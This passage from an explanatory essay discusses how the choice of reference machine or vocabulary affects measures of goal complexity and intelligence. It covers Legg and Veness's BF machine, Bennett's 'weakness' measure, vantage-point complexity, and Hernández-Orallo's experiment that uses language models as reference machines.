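These are minor changes to one language, and Legg and Veness expect larger changes to matter more. For example, a machine based on Lisp would favour agents good with lists, and one based on Prolog, a language for logical rules, would favour agents good at logic. Legg and Veness call their result "one data point", though they are somewhat encouraged that BF was the first and only machine they tried.

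Legg and Veness also describe a related test by other researchers, in which people did no better than a simple learning program in environments of three, six or nine states. They suspect that the random patterns in these environments suit algorithms better than people. If so, the choice of environments helped determine the result, even though the test was meant to be fair to both.

For people who want to use a more complicated machine, Legg and Veness suggest one that resembles the real world, so that each challenge is about as likely in the test as in life. This would give assessors a good reason to choose one machine over another, but someone would still have to decide whose life the machine should resemble, because a fisherman and an accountant face different challenges.

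### Bennett's argument

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, thinks the search for an objective measure of complexity is a mistake. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) argues that complexity is a property of a description's form, whereas what matters for intelligence is what the described rule does.

In Bennett's formalism, a fact is the set of world states in which it holds. A vocabulary is the set of facts that a language can express with a single symbol. A statement combines symbols that can all be true together, and its complexity is the number of symbols in the shortest equivalent statement.

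Suppose the vocabulary has a symbol for every possible fact. "The left tile is clean and the right tile is clean" holds in some set of states, and that set is itself a fact, so one symbol can replace the whole statement. The same is true of every other statement, however long, so they all have a complexity of 1. This is like giving the reference machine a built-in instruction for every goal, not just Go. Bennett concludes that statements differ in complexity only because real vocabularies are limited.

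Bennett's alternative is weakness, the number of statements in the language that contain a given statement, including the statement itself. If the vocabulary has just two symbols, a and b, which can both be true at once, "a" has a weakness of 2, because "a" and "a and b" both contain it, while "a and b" has a weakness of 1. A learner that prefers weak rules chooses the rule that fits its examples while ruling out as little else as possible. In earlier work, Bennett proved that, if all tasks are equally likely, this learner needs the fewest examples to generalise correctly, and that preferring the shortest rules doesn't guarantee this. In experiments, choosing weak rules instead of short ones improved the rate of correct generalisation by 110–500%.

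Short explanations often work well in practice. Bennett argues that this is because people design languages, and natural selection shapes organisms, to handle many tasks with a limited vocabulary. Weak rules then tend to get short descriptions, so shortness correlates with success without causing it. Similarly, arriving at hospital by ambulance correlates with dying because serious injury makes both more likely.

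The argument about complexity is convincing, but weakness also depends on a vocabulary. Suppose a language has symbols for "clean", "dirty", "muddy" and "dusty", and only dirty floors can be muddy or dusty. "Dirty" then has a weakness of 4, because we can add "muddy", "dusty", both or neither, while "clean" has a weakness of 1. If we replace "muddy" and "dusty" with "waxed" and "polished", which apply only to clean floors, the two values swap. The proof that weak rules are best also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which is another choice of weights. Bennett's experiments are evidence that weakness can be a better guide to learning than length, but they don't show that it avoids a reference point.

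Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, also give up on absolute simplicity. They note that we can describe any preference as a preference for simplicity by choosing a language that gives short codes to whatever we prefer. They respond by making the reference point explicit, measuring how accessible something is from an "information vantage point", meaning everything an agent already has. The text of *Hamlet*, for example, is long when written out in full, shorter as a compressed file, and only three words long ("Text of Hamlet") for a reader who has memorised the play.

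Measuring a goal's complexity relative to what the agent knows avoids an arbitrary reference point. But as with conditional Kolmogorov complexity, anyone who wants a single score for a goal still has to choose a reference point.

### Reference machines and units of measurement

People could also agree on one machine and say which one they used. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) measures descriptions on a single reference machine, separate from the system whose work it counts, so that it can compare the work needed for the same goal from different starting points. A defender of this approach can argue that length is not subjective even though the metre is arbitrary.

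A shared machine makes results reproducible, since two laboratories that use the same version of Python and the same records of outcomes can check each other's scores. But changing the machine can change which of two goals is more complex. Switching to the machine with Go built in takes 9,999 bits off one goal and adds a bit to the others. A change from metres to feet, by contrast, multiplies every length by the same number, so it never changes which of two tables is longer.

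The basket of goods that statisticians use to compare the cost of living is a closer analogy. One city can be more expensive than another if the basket contains a lot of rent, and cheaper if it contains a lot of restaurant meals. Publishing the basket lets others check the calculation, but the ranking still depends on the basket's contents.

Experiments can partly settle how closely realistic machines resemble units of measurement. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses language models as reference machines. The task is to continue a sequence such as H, H, L, B, B, C, the first letters of the chemical elements in order. A program is a hint in English, such as "chemical elements", and its length in bits depends on how improbable those words are under the model, given the sequence. The difficulty of the puzzle is the length of the best hint found, plus the logarithm of the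 number of tokens the model processes to produce the answer.

Twelve other models then attempted the puzzles without hints. Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. If two reference machines differ only in their unit, the abilities measured with them should be proportional, with no constant added. Temperatures in kelvin and Rankine are related this way because both scales start at absolute zero.

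The results for three reference machines fit this prediction well. Abilities measured with different machines had correlations of at least 0.985. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with the larger Qwen3-14B, while Phi-4-reasoning gave about the same abilities as Qwen3-14B. The intercepts of the fitted lines were at most 7 bits from zero, which is within the margin of error.

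The comparison with units fits the scores of individual puzzles less well. The twelve models got similar ability scores whether the reference machine was Qwen3-14B or Phi-4-reasoning, but on the 28 puzzles that both could score, the median difficulty was 13 bits with Qwen3-14B and 24 with Phi-4-reasoning. No single conversion factor fits both results. The disagreement on difficulty matters more for goal complexity than the agreement on abilities, because a goal is more like a puzzle than like a model taking the test. All three reference machines are language models that have learned from human writing, so their agreement is little evidence about machines that haven't.

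Hernández-Orallo also found that, on the same 28 puzzles, each reference machine's own difficulty scores predicted its successes better than the other machine's scores did. The difference was clear for Qwen3-14B and slight for Phi-4-reasoning. For the twelve other models, the two sets of scores predicted success about equally well. The test therefore doesn't rank the reference machines. A standards body that used an AI company's model as its reference would similarly need to leave that model out of its ranking.

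*From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws on universal intelligence to distinguish artificial general intelligence from superintelligence, but doesn't choose a reference machine. It argues that exact thresholds are unnecessary because the measure is continuous, which is reasonable for a rough scale. But the paper also places AIXI at the top of the scale by definition, and that is true only if AIXI and the scale use the same reference machine.

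A more cautious assessor could name several programming languages that people use and report only the comparisons that come out the same in every language. Typing out the random digits would almost certainly have a longer description than winning at Go in all of them, because the gap is more than three million bits. The lock and the lamp are only 100 bits apart, about a dozen characters of code, so their order could easily change from one language to another.
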